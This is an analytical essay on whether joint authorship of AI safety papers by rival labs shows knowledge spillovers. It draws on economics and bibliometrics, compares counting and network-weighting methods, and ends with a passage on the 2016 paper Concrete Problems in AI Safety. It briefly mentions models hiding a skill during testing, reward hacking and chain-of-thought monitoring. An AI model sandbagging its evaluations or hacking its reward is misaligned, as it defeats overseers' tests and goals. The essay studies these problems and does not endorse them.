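# Cross-lab co-authorship of AI safety papers as a measure of knowledge spillovers

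## What a knowledge spillover is and how a shared byline might record one

Cross-lab co-authorship occurs when researchers at competing AI companies are named as authors on the same paper. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, such a paper may be evidence that the companies share what they learn about safety while competing on products. But researchers can also share a byline after exchanging very little knowledge, so each paper needs to be checked individually.

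Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known, and Amazon trains large models too. They compete for customers, computing power and a fairly small group of researchers, some of whom have worked at several of the labs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging its in-house team, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014.

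Bylines (the printed lists of authors and affiliations) can vary a lot, as in these two papers published nine years apart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its byline lists six people: three at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is about a model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. Humans can often read this text, and the paper asked developers to preserve that safety opportunity, which training choices could destroy. Its byline lists 41 people: 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one each from Meta and Amazon, and 17 from a government institute, non-profits, universities and smaller companies.

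Alone, the 2016 byline shows only that three people at Google and one at OpenAI endorsed a text, and the 2025 byline shows the same for 24 people at five companies. Neither shows that one company's research improved because of another's. The longer byline is not obviously better evidence, because six people can plausibly write a paper together, while some in a group of 41 probably read a draft, sent comments and agreed to be listed.

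### Knowledge spillovers and rent spillovers

A knowledge spillover occurs when one firm produces knowledge that improves another firm's work, and the second firm doesn't fully pay for it. Spillovers are possible because knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty describe spillovers as an external benefit, in which one party's spending on research makes it easier for others to innovate.

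Economists have long had trouble distinguishing knowledge spillovers from what later economists named rent spillovers, which look similar in the data. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of R&D to Productivity*, gave the example of the computer industry. Computers were improving very fast, but competition kept their makers from charging for all of the improvement, and official price indices missed most of it. Firms that bought computers therefore appeared to become more productive through the computer makers' research. Griliches regarded this as a problem of measuring underpriced inputs. He reserved "true spillovers" for ideas that one industry's research teams borrow from the results of another's. The two need not occur together. Makers of photographic equipment and scientific instruments, for example, may buy little from each other and still learn a good deal from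 each other's research.

The same distinction applies to AI. A lab that trains a better model because this year's chips do more per dollar receives a rent spillover from the chip maker. If its engineers find a fault in their own training method because they understood something a rival had worked out, the lab receives a knowledge spillover. A joint safety paper could record only this second kind.

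In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, a survey first published in 1992, Griliches (1998) concluded, with reservations, that knowledge spillovers are real and large. One study he reviewed, by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, followed 17 manufacturing innovations and estimated a median return of 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. The difference includes gains to customers, so it does not measure the spread of ideas alone. Griliches thought the studies pointed in the same direction overall, but he worried that journals might not be publishing null results.

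### The pool model

The standard way to put spillovers into an equation also comes from the 1979 paper. A firm's output depends on its ordinary inputs, on its own stock of research, and on a pool of outside research that it can draw on:

$$Y_i = B\,X_i^{1-\gamma}\,K_i^{\gamma}\,S_i^{\mu}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} K_j$$

Here $Y_i$ is the output of firm $i$, $X_i$ its labour and equipment, $K_i$ its accumulated research and $B$ a constant. The pool $S_i$ is the sum of the other firms' research stocks, each multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$, the fraction of firm $j$'s knowledge that firm $i$ effectively borrows. The exponents $\gamma$ and $\mu$ measure how strongly output responds to the firm's own research and to the pool. If $\mu$ is zero, outside research has no effect on the firm's output.

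As an invented example, suppose lab A has two rivals, B with a research stock of 100 and C with a stock of 50. A borrows a tenth of what B knows and a fiftieth of what C knows, so its pool is 10 + 1 = 11. If a collaboration raises the weight on B from 0.10 to 0.12, the pool grows to 13, or by 18 percent. With $\mu$ at 0.2, the high value that Griliches tried in a rough calculation for the whole economy, A's output rises by about 3.4 percent. A small change in one weight can therefore matter when the rival knows a lot, and the difficulty is finding out whether the weight changed.

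In the simplest version of the model, every firm in an industry draws on the same pool of knowledge. Griliches saw that comparing firms within the industry then reveals nothing about spillovers, because the pool is equal for all of them. The frontier labs are close to this case, since they are few, they work on much the same problems, and their staff can all read whatever any of them publishes. A joint paper is therefore informative only if it marks a flow of knowledge from B to A that other readers of the published paper did not get.

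Economists have tried several stand-ins for the weights. Adam Jaffe, in 1986 work that Griliches discusses, used technological proximity. He scored how much two firms' patents overlapped across patent classes, on the assumption that firms with similar portfolios benefit more from each other's results. His pool variable had a positive effect on firms' output and patenting and a negative effect on their profits and market value, which fits the idea that firms learn from a rival's research but also face stronger competition because of it. This measure would be of little use for frontier labs, because nearly every pair would score high, and a high score shows only that two firms could learn from each other.

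Patent citations come closer to recording a spillover directly. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, treated a citation as part of the "paper trail" left by a flow of knowledge. They matched patents that universities had applied for in 1975 and 1980 with corporate patents of the same class and year, then traced the roughly 10,000 later patents that cited any of them. The citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patents more often than the existing concentration of related research would predict.

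That last comparison is the most useful part to borrow. Citations to Stanford patents might come from Silicon Valley because many semiconductor engineers live there, so the study had to control for where the engineers already were. Two AI labs that adopt the same safety test after a joint paper pose the same problem, because they may have adopted it anyway. The natural control is whether labs outside the paper adopted the test over the same period.

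Researchers who used citations to track knowledge flows knew that the measure was noisy. Patent examiners add citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that hers cites. *The Meaning of Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, 2000) surveyed inventors and found that around half of citations matched no communication the inventors were aware of, although they did report more communication with cited patents than with placebo patents included in the survey. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen) compared citations with survey answers from industrial laboratories and concluded that citations reflect written, codified knowledge from public research but appear to miss knowledge that flows privately or through contracts.

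Co-authorship is attractive for this reason. People who write together talk, and in talking they share what they don't write down, such as which approaches failed and which settings matter. Using collaboration as a weight has precedent. *Innovation, spillovers, and university-industry collaboration* (2009) found that the effect of academic research on innovation in Dutch regions depended on collaboration networks as well as on distance. The economist Attila Varga helped build an index for European regions that values a network by how much the partners know and how much they collaborate, which is nearly the same as $w_{ij}K_j$.

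Applying regional findings to labs is risky for two reasons. First, a regional study averages over many collaborations, whereas the frontier labs have produced only a handful of prominent joint safety papers. Second, a simple count gives each paper equal weight. The 2025 paper would add one to all ten pairings of its five companies, including Meta and Amazon, which had one author each.

The errors may also not cancel out. In the 1992 study, Jaffe and colleagues argued that spurious citations made their test conservative, because random noise blurs a geographic pattern rather than creating one. They added that this argument would fail if the spurious citations were more geographically concentrated than the real ones. That is a real possibility with bylines, because anyone who wants a safety statement to carry authority will ask people at the most prominent labs to sign it. Signatures that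 record no flow of knowledge would then link exactly the pairs of companies under study.

### From a signature to a better product

A joint byline records a spillover only if the authors worked together, knowledge moved from one to another as they did, that knowledge then reached the recipient's employer, and the employer used it.

Suppose Ana works at Alder and Ben at Birch, two rival labs, and they co-author a paper on detecting models that hide a skill during testing. In the good case, Ana shows Ben a way of prompting the model that Alder found by trial and error. Ben takes it to Birch's testing team, which uses it before a release to catch a hidden skill it would otherwise have missed. Birch's work improves without any payment to Alder.

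Any of these steps can fail. A third party may have written the paper, with Ana and Ben each approving a draft without communicating with each other. Or they may have worked together but each written up what both labs already knew, so Ben learned nothing new. If he did learn the trick, he may sit in a research group that the testing team never consults, or he may leave Birch a month later and take the trick with him. And if the testing team does hear of the trick, it may find it too slow and release the model without it.

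Moderate confidence in each link of the chain can leave little confidence in the result. In a made-up example, if each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance of holding.

A byline is weak evidence for the first link and weaker still for the others. The 2025 paper carries a note that it represents the views of its individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions, so its byline doesn't show whether the third and fourth links hold. Evidence for those has to come from code, a lab's later papers, or its system cards, the documents that a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Timing matters too. Griliches expected spillovers to take longer to appear than the effects of a firm's own research, because of secrecy and the time needed to turn ideas into products,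 and he distrusted studies that found an immediate benefit. If a lab already followed a practice when its staff signed a paper recommending it, the paper is unlikely to be the reason the lab adopted it.

### Four readings of a joint paper

On the most favourable reading, staff of two labs did the research in a joint paper together, contributing design, code, data or analysis, and at least the first two links hold. We would then expect the companies to have divided the work, and the paper to contain material that neither could easily have produced alone.

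A shared byline could instead be a signal. By letting its staff sign a paper, a company can show regulators, recruits and rivals that it takes a risk seriously, even if nobody learned anything. How much an outsider should infer from the byline depends on how much an insincere company would have had to give up to sign as well.

Researchers who change employers also keep their collaborators, so a paper that two friends began at one company may come out under two company names. John Schulman co-wrote the 2016 paper while at OpenAI and endorsed the 2025 one from Thinking Machines, a newer company. Knowledge may well move with a researcher, but the new employer gets it by hiring and pays a salary for it, so it would be a mistake to read the byline as cooperation between the two firms.

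The remaining possibility is that an outside organiser has the idea, drafts the text and gathers signatures from the labs. The 2025 paper partly fits this description. Its two corresponding authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. But it also names three senior authors, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which fits a more shared effort. With an organiser, knowledge may flow from the organiser to each lab without any passing between the labs, yet a co-authorship count would still record a link between competitors.

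These readings can overlap. One paper may be real research for four of its authors and a gesture for the next twenty.

### Would rivals share safety knowledge more readily?

Labs might reasonably choose to share safety methods with their rivals. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that even small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. If the public and legislators do not distinguish carefully between AI companies, that loss falls on all of them, so a lab gains when its rival's model is safer. By contrast, a rival's improvement in capability mostly takes customers from the lab. *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of R&D to Productivity* makes the related point that when private knowledge gets out, the owner's loss is not a loss to society. If customers would not have paid for a safety method anyway, the owner loses little either. Shared tests also make results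 from different labs comparable.

However, much safety knowledge is also capability knowledge. A method that makes a model do what people ask makes it both safer and easier to sell. Safety may itself be a selling point, in which case a lab has the usual reason to protect its lead. Disclosure can also reveal more than the safety result. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer which deploys a model with a new architecture and no readable chain of thought might record that decision in the system card. This would be useful to the public, but every competitor would also learn what kind of architecture the developer had got to work. A lab that can count on its rivals' safety research also has less reason to fund its own.

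Whether a lab shares a piece of knowledge probably depends on how much it would lose by doing so. It loses almost nothing by sharing a list of open problems, and little more by sharing a general method of testing. It would lose much more by sharing details of how it trains its best model, even where they bear directly on safety. Joint papers should therefore mostly cover knowledge that labs lose little by sharing, and a run of them would be weak evidence about how freely labs share more sensitive knowledge.

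## What counts of joint papers capture and miss

A count of joint papers can suggest which labs have more contact without anyone having to judge each paper separately. If staff of two labs sign ten papers together in a year, and staff of another two sign none, the first pair probably has more contact. But a count leaves out people who work together and never publish together, and it includes people who sign the same paper without having worked together. Researchers who study science have measured the first error reasonably well, mostly in universities. The second is harder to measure, and it is the more serious of the two for position papers, which argue for a view and report no new experiment.

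### Collaborations that leave no joint paper

*What is Research Collaboration?* (Katz and Martin, 1997) argues that co-authorship is only a partial indicator of collaboration. It also distinguishes levels of collaboration that counts of joint papers tend to merge, and shows that two institutions can appear to collaborate when no two individuals have. For instance, if a researcher with posts at two institutions writes a paper alone, a database will record a link between her employers. The same could happen with AI labs if someone who has just changed jobs lists both the old company and the new one.

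Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, studied collaboration more directly by interviewing scientists about what went into their collaborations and what reward each person received. She then classified the contributions of co-authors and of people thanked in acknowledgements. About half of the collaborations did not appear in the published record because they were not rewarded at all. About a third earned only an acknowledgement. If those two groups don't overlap, roughly one collaboration in six led to co-authorship.

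That yield is low partly because Laudel used a broad definition, under which people can collaborate without sharing a research goal. *What is co-authorship?* (Ponomariov and Boardman, 2016) used a narrower one. It drew on a national survey of scientists and engineers at US research universities that asked each respondent to name up to five close research collaborators at the same university and up to five elsewhere. The 1,581 respondents in the analysis named 7,272 people, and the data were complete for 5,621 of these relationships. Only slightly more than half of the relationships had produced a joint journal article in the previous two years. Some of the others were presumably still working towards one, so the two-year window understates how many collaborations lead to an article. Still, a count of joint articles from those two years would have missed almost half of these close collaborations.

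Ponomariov and Boardman also found that the length of a relationship was the most consistent predictor of whether it led to a joint paper. Pairs who had known each other for more than three years were about 25 percentage points more likely to have published together than newer pairs. Pairs who communicated less than once a month were 11 points less likely to have done so than pairs in daily contact. Pairs who had written a grant proposal together in the same two years were also less likely to have published together, probably because the proposal took up their time. Ponomariov and Boardman concluded that shared authorship probably depends more on the relationship between two people than on the intellectual contribution each one makes.

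If the same holds in AI companies, joint bylines show to a fair extent which researchers have known each other for a long time. Some joint papers by frontier labs may then exist only because old colleagues now have different employers. The survey also found that collaborators at different universities were 15 points more likely to have published together than collaborators at the same one. This isn't evidence that rivals publish together readily. Ponomariov and Boardman point out that scientists have more potential partners outside their own university than inside it, and two universities don't usually need to keep research from each other.

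Company data are a better guide here. Lundberg, Tomson and Lundkvist (2006), in *Collaboration uncovered*, compared records of the papers a medical university had written with companies and the funding it had received from them. Together the two records identified 436 companies. A third of the companies that had provided funding had no joint paper with the university, and only 16 percent of the companies that had written a paper with it appeared in the funding records.

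These fractions are enough to work out roughly how the 436 companies divide. If $x$ companies appear in both records, there are about $1.5x$ funders and $6.25x$ co-authoring companies, so

$$1.5x + 6.25x - x = 436, \qquad x \approx 65.$$

That leaves about 32 companies that funded the university but never published with it, and about 339 that published with it but don't appear in the funding records. Lundberg and colleagues also found a case in which the two measures gave conflicting trends over time. An analyst with only the list of papers would have missed relatively few companies, but couldn't have told which of the roughly 400 on the list were also recorded as funders.

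Besides joint papers, a second record of collaboration between two AI labs might be a contract for access to each other's models or an agreement to test models jointly, but outsiders rarely see such documents. Collaborations between rival labs are also probably less likely to lead to a paper than those between universities, because either lab can block publication and both may have reasons to.

### Names that record no collaboration

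None of this helps much with the opposite error, which is counting co-authors who barely worked together. Ponomariov and Boardman began with relationships that their respondents had described as collaborations, so they could not find co-authors whom a respondent had barely dealt with. The 339 companies without recorded funding may have collaborated closely without paying for it.

The clearest false positive is honorary authorship, in which someone appears on a byline without having contributed enough, by the standards of the field, to count as an author. People disagree about how much is enough. The historians Mario Biagioli and Peter Galison, whose work Ponomariov and Boardman draw on, treat authorship as a reward for contributing capital, which can be intellectual work but also grant money, equipment, a supply of graduate students or a position at the centre of a new network. Ponomariov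 and Boardman add that they have themselves been listed as authors for contributions of capital.

A frontier lab has plenty of capital of this kind to contribute. It can provide computing time or access to an unreleased model, and a paper on AI risk carries more weight if someone from the lab signs it. Access to a model could well transfer knowledge, since its users will learn about it, but adding a well-known name to a paper may transfer none.

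The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to meet four conditions: they must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and analysis, helped draft the paper or revise it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy. Anyone who doesn't meet all four should get an acknowledgement instead. Ponomariov and Boardman object that nobody can practically verify whether an author met the conditions, and as far as they know nobody systematically tries.

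The conditions also fit position papers awkwardly. Suppose that Clara, who works at a frontier lab, receives a nearly finished draft two weeks before it comes out. She sends back a page of comments, one of which fixes a weak argument, and approves the result. She may also be happy to answer for it. But the paper has no data or experiments, and she had no part in deciding what it would argue, so a strict editor would move her to the acknowledgements. The organisers have a strong reason to keep her on the byline, because the paper is partly meant to show that people at the labs agree with it.

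Long author lists make the problem worse, because a paper with $n$ authors has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of authors, a number that grows roughly with the square of $n$. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has six authors and 15 pairs, while *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) has 41 authors and 820 pairs. The 2016 paper has three pairs who worked for different AI companies (each of the three Google authors with the one from OpenAI), and the 2025 paper has 196. An analyst who counted these pairs would conclude that the later paper created about 65 times as much contact between companies. Some of its authors surely did talk at length, but it's hard to believe that most of the 196 pairs did.

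One partial remedy is a contribution statement, which lists what each person did. Writers in medical journals proposed a version of this in the 1990s. They wanted to list the people who did the work as contributors, with each person's part specified, and senior figures who had only supervised or advised as guarantors. For a cross-lab paper (one whose authors list at least two competing frontier labs as employers), such a statement could distinguish some cases that look the same in a byline. If staff of two labs are both listed under the experiments, they very likely exchanged code or data. If all the lab staff are listed under comments on the draft, an outside organiser probably did the writing.

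But authors write contribution statements themselves, often after some negotiation over credit, so the statements have the same weakness as the four conditions. They also record effort, so they can show that two people ran an experiment together but not whether either of them learned anything their employer could use.

### Full, fractional and first-author counts

Even an analyst who takes bylines at face value has to decide how to divide credit for a paper, and the choice makes a large difference to how cooperative the labs appear. Full counting credits every institution on the byline with one whole paper. Fractional counting divides one paper among the institutions, usually in proportion to how many authors each has. A third approach credits the whole paper to the first author's institution.

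Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used fractional counting in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper and half of its citations. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

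This rule gives Google DeepMind 11/41 of the 2025 position paper, or 0.27. OpenAI receives 0.15, Anthropic 0.12, and Meta and Amazon 0.02 each. Full counting would give each of the five a whole paper. Fractional counting is clearly more sensible for Meta and Amazon, which had one author apiece. But it oddly gives OpenAI slightly more credit for the 2016 paper, where it had one author out of six (0.17), than for the 2025 paper, where it had six out of 41. The rule also corrects only for the length of the author list, not for honorary authorship, because it treats all authors on a paper as equal. Somebody who drafted half the text of the 2025 paper gets the same 1/41 as somebody who read it once.

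Strauss and colleagues report that fractional counting reduced the number of papers and citations across their whole sample by around two-fifths. Their figures for general research on generative AI suggest that the reduction was larger for universities than for companies. The universities' total fell 41 percent, from 6,104 papers to 3,578, while the companies' total fell 29 percent, from 2,157 to 1,527. The smaller fall probably means that company papers had fewer outside authors than university papers did.

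The combined fractional credit for companies as a group doesn't measure how often they worked with each other. When Google DeepMind and OpenAI write a paper together, they split the credit between them, so the combined total is the same as if one company had written the paper alone.

Strauss and colleagues took most of their records from OpenAlex, an open database, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect those from the company's website. Someone who searched only OpenAlex for joint papers would probably have concluded that Anthropic never co-authored anything with another lab. The dataset also lists only one affiliation for each author, which simplifies the counting but hides people who hold two posts at once and might carry knowledge between them.

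Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a method close to the first-author approach. To find out what kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were doing, they collected 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that either appeared on one of the companies' websites or had a first author who worked there. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model. Ten were about robustness to unusual inputs and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities. They found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting.

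The first-author rule is reasonable for that purpose, since it keeps papers strongly connected with a company and leaves out those where an employee helped with someone else's project. But it is close to useless for counting cooperation. It attributes a joint paper by two labs only to the first author's lab, and it can exclude a paper led by an outsider, however many lab employees sign it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* came out a year too late for the dataset, but the first-author rule alone would have excluded it despite its 24 company authors, because its first author works at the UK AI Security Institute. It would have qualified only if one of the three companies had put it on its website.

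Small corpora are also sensitive to mistakes. Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their study because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers. Their method also cannot include unpublished research, which they consider a potentially significant limitation.

### A network of 200 papers

A group of doctoral students in social science at Columbia University studied cooperation more directly by mapping the network of co-authors. They selected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They wanted the papers to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so they began with landmark papers, followed discussions on social media and online forums, and checked the result against four reading lists compiled by experts.

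In the institutional version of the network, each institution is a node, and a joint paper creates a link between two nodes. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other single institution, yet they ranked well below the elite universities in eigenvector centrality. This is a measure of how well connected a node is, in which connections to well-connected nodes count for more. The score $x_i$ of institution $i$ satisfies

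$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with each other. The students read the low ranks as a sign that the labs are insular.

They may well be right, and the uneven effect of fractional counting in Strauss and colleagues' data is consistent with their view. But a low score can have more than one cause. A lab that publishes mostly alone will score low because a paper from a single institution adds nothing to any $A_{ij}$. Two labs that publish with each other fairly often but seldom with universities could also score low, since a university with dozens of well-connected partners accumulates a much higher score. A low score is therefore possible both for labs that rarely cooperate with rivals and for labs that do so fairly often.

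The students also found that a small group of people connects much of the network. Fewer than 10 percent of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60 percent of the top quarter of authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed employer in mid-career. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that people who move between institutions carry the field's knowledge with them.

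But part of the result is close to automatic. An author with only one paper in the corpus can't have different affiliations on different papers. She also can't do much bridging, because all her co-authors are already linked directly through that paper. With 1,815 authors and only 200 papers, most authors probably appear once, so the students are mostly comparing people with several papers to people with one. A fairer test would include only authors with at least two papers and check whether those who moved are still more central than those who stayed.

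The students published the network online and asked for criticism, and readers mainly objected to the corpus. One thought 200 papers was far too few. He pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors from labs and elsewhere, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that similar programmes might bring the total to between 400 and 500. Such programmes borrow their mentors from other institutions, which could help explain why universities looked so central. The students agreed and added that fellows might give their graduate school as their affiliation, in which case some work supervised by a lab employee would appear in the network as university research.

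Another reader objected that the corpus reflects what a few people and websites treat as canonical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers, so even a strict filter for relevance would leave far more papers than the corpus contains. The students replied that citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship, because a paper may cite another to disagree with it. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared distortion in a field whose contributors come from many disciplines. They agreed to compare their results with a larger corpus eventually, and were considering a comparison with AI capabilities research to see whether the pattern is specific to safety.

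The choice of corpus probably matters more for counting cross-lab papers than for most other questions. Papers become canonical partly because well-known people sign them, and a position paper with authors from five companies is the sort of paper that reading lists include. A hand-picked corpus may therefore contain too many prominent joint papers and too few small ones, such as a workshop paper by two friends at different labs.

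### Larger datasets that sort papers another way

Larger collections avoid hand-picking, but researchers built them to answer other questions. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one of the two fields, and that 5 percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

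They studied the division between topics, so a safety paper by OpenAI and Google DeepMind counts as a collaboration within safety, just like one by two people in the same office. Two of their choices would also remove much of the relevant evidence. They left out preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, though many statements from the labs circulate in that form. They also limited the author network to people with at least two papers, which excluded 78 percent of authors. That is a sensible way to study lasting communities, but it leaves out lab employees who co-author one safety paper and then go back to other work.

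*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) does include preprints. Its corpus has 3,555 papers, 1,780 of them on safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 labs and individual researchers to a set of peer-reviewed papers, because the newest safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. This makes the corpus a better starting point for finding cross-lab papers, although they used it to map the themes of safety and ethics research rather than co-authorship.

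The share of AI safety papers that are cross-lab papers could vary several times over depending on which count of safety papers is the denominator. Delaney and colleagues count 80, the Columbia students 200, Strauss and colleagues 1,178, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh 1,780. Roytburg and Miller classify 2,874 papers as purely about safety. These counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so none of them is simply wrong.

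In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) sorted authors by employer across AI research in general. Because the usual databases omit many conference papers or leave out where the authors worked, they extracted affiliations from the PDF files of 20,549 papers at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Institution names varied so much that four people still spent about 35 hours classifying the ones on which the automatic methods disagreed. In total, 1,919 papers, about 9 percent, had at least one author from a company and at least one from academia.

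The categories also don't show how often rival companies write papers together, because a paper by two rivals and no university counts as industry alone. The ten companies with the most joint papers have 2,105 between them, more than the 1,919 papers in the whole set, so some papers must be counted for at least two companies. A few of these may be by two branches of Microsoft, since the ranking lists Microsoft Research Asia separately, but others may well be by competitors. Yamauchi and Katsurai released their affiliation data, so somebody could check without collecting anything new.

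Of these six datasets, only the Columbia network's method includes links between individual labs. Its published results cover how central each lab is and what kinds of institution cluster together, but not how many papers any two labs wrote together. The other five assign papers to a company, sector, topic or theme, and none has a separate category for cross-lab papers.

### How the choice of weights changes the ranking

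A list of cross-lab papers would not settle how much each one should count. The Columbia students used one formula for institutions and another for individuals, and applying both to a few well-known papers gives contradictory results.

For institutions, the strength of the link between A and B that a paper creates is

$$W_{AB} = \ln(1 + n_A n_B),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of authors from each. The product is the number of pairs with one author on each side, so it rewards papers on which both institutions are well represented. A ten-author paper with five people from each scores $\ln 26$, or 3.26, while a split of nine and one scores $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The logarithm stops papers with very many authors from overwhelming everything else.

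For individuals, every pair of authors on a paper with $n$ authors receives a link of strength

$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Two people who write a paper with no other co-authors get a link of strength 1. The link is weaker when a paper has more co-authors, on the reasonable assumption that people in a larger group work less closely with each other.

The relevant link in three of the papers is between OpenAI and the Google-owned team on the byline. These are the 2016 agenda paper, the 2025 position paper, and a 2017 paper on an experiment in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems from human preferences. The calculation assumes that the 2017 paper has six authors, with three from DeepMind, two from OpenAI, and one counted for neither.

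| | 2016 agenda paper | 2017 experiment | 2025 position paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6 | 6 | 41 |
| Pairs joining the two labs | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 11 × 6 = 66 |
| Institutional weight | 1.39 | 1.95 | 4.20 |
| Individual weight, per pair | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Individual weight, summed over those pairs | 1.34 | 2.68 | 10.44 |
| Those pairs as a share of all author pairs | 20% | 40% | 8% |

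The position paper creates a link more than twice as strong as the experiment does under the institutional weight. It falls from first place to last under the individual weight, where the connection between any two of its authors is about a third as strong as between two of the experiment's authors. The other two papers tie because the individual weight depends only on the number of authors.

Adding up the individual weights over all the pairs that join the two labs puts the position paper back in first place, by a wider margin than before, because the square root is a mild discount. On a paper with $n$ authors, each author has $n-1$ links of strength $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which add up to $\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 2.2 for someone on a six-author paper and 6.3 for someone on the position paper, so being on the position paper still makes a person look much better connected. A stricter discount of $1/(n-1)$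 would give every author a total of 1 per paper. The sums for the two labs would then be 0.6 for the agenda paper, 1.2 for the experiment and 1.65 for the position paper, so the order would stay the same but the gap between the last two would be much smaller.

The bottom row applies fractional counting to links, dividing one unit of credit equally among all the pairs of authors on a paper. With this method, the experiment comes first, the agenda paper second and the position paper a distant third, because only 66 of the position paper's 820 author pairs link Google DeepMind to OpenAI.

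The institutional weight seems the least suitable of these for studying spillovers. On the position paper, the single author from Meta gives Meta a link to Google DeepMind of $\ln 12$, or 2.48. The 2017 experiment gives DeepMind and OpenAI a link of only 1.95, although one person's co-authorship is very unlikely to have spread more knowledge than an experiment that two labs ran together. The weight also undervalues repeated small collaborations. If scores add up across papers, two labs with six joint papers, each written by one person from each lab, would get 4.16. That is slightly less than OpenAI and Google DeepMind get from the position paper alone, even though six joint papers would normally suggest a close working relationship.

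Small decisions about which lab an author belongs to also change the results. Counting the sixth author of the 2017 paper for OpenAI would raise OpenAI's institutional weight from 1.95 to 2.30. How to treat Google is a larger choice. Delaney and colleagues leave Google Brain out of their count before its 2023 merger with DeepMind. If an analyst keeps the old names, OpenAI has three links with one paper each, to Google Brain, DeepMind and Google DeepMind. Merging them produces a single link supported by three papers over nine years, which looks much more like a lasting relationship.

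An advantage of the individual weight per pair and the share of all author pairs is that a paper with many authors doesn't automatically outrank one by a small team. But the formulas use little information. The 2016 and 2017 papers have six authors each and get the same score under the individual weight, although the first is a list of research problems and the second reports an experiment that needed code and data.

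## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

The history of the 2016 paper gives a better idea of what knowledge passed between the labs than any formula based on its byline. Several of its authors have described how they came to write it, and its acknowledgements name 29 people whom a co-authorship count would leave out.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by an AI system's poor design. Much of the public discussion of accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they thought this focus encouraged needless speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, especially those that used reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can.

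"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. If the designer gives the system the wrong goal, the system may damage things that the goal doesn't mention (negative side effects) or find a trick that satisfies the goal as written but not as intended (reward hacking). If the designer knows the right goal but can't often check whether the system is meeting it, the problem is keeping the system safe with only occasional checks (scalable oversight). A system with the right goal can still do harm because it hasn't learned enough. Safe exploration means trying out new actions without disastrous results, and robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

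The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices. Suppose it earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need another for damaging the walls, another for shorting an electrical socket, and so on. A more general remedy is to penalise change itself. If $s_0$ is the initial state of the room, $s_i$ its present state and $d$ a measure of the distance between them, the robot would maximise something like

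$$\text{reward} - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a change counts against it. Amodei and colleagues called this approach very naive, because the robot would also resist changes that other people made. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that carries on. They suggested starting with a toy environment full of vases and rearranging the obstacles in every trial, so that the agent couldn't simply learn one layout.

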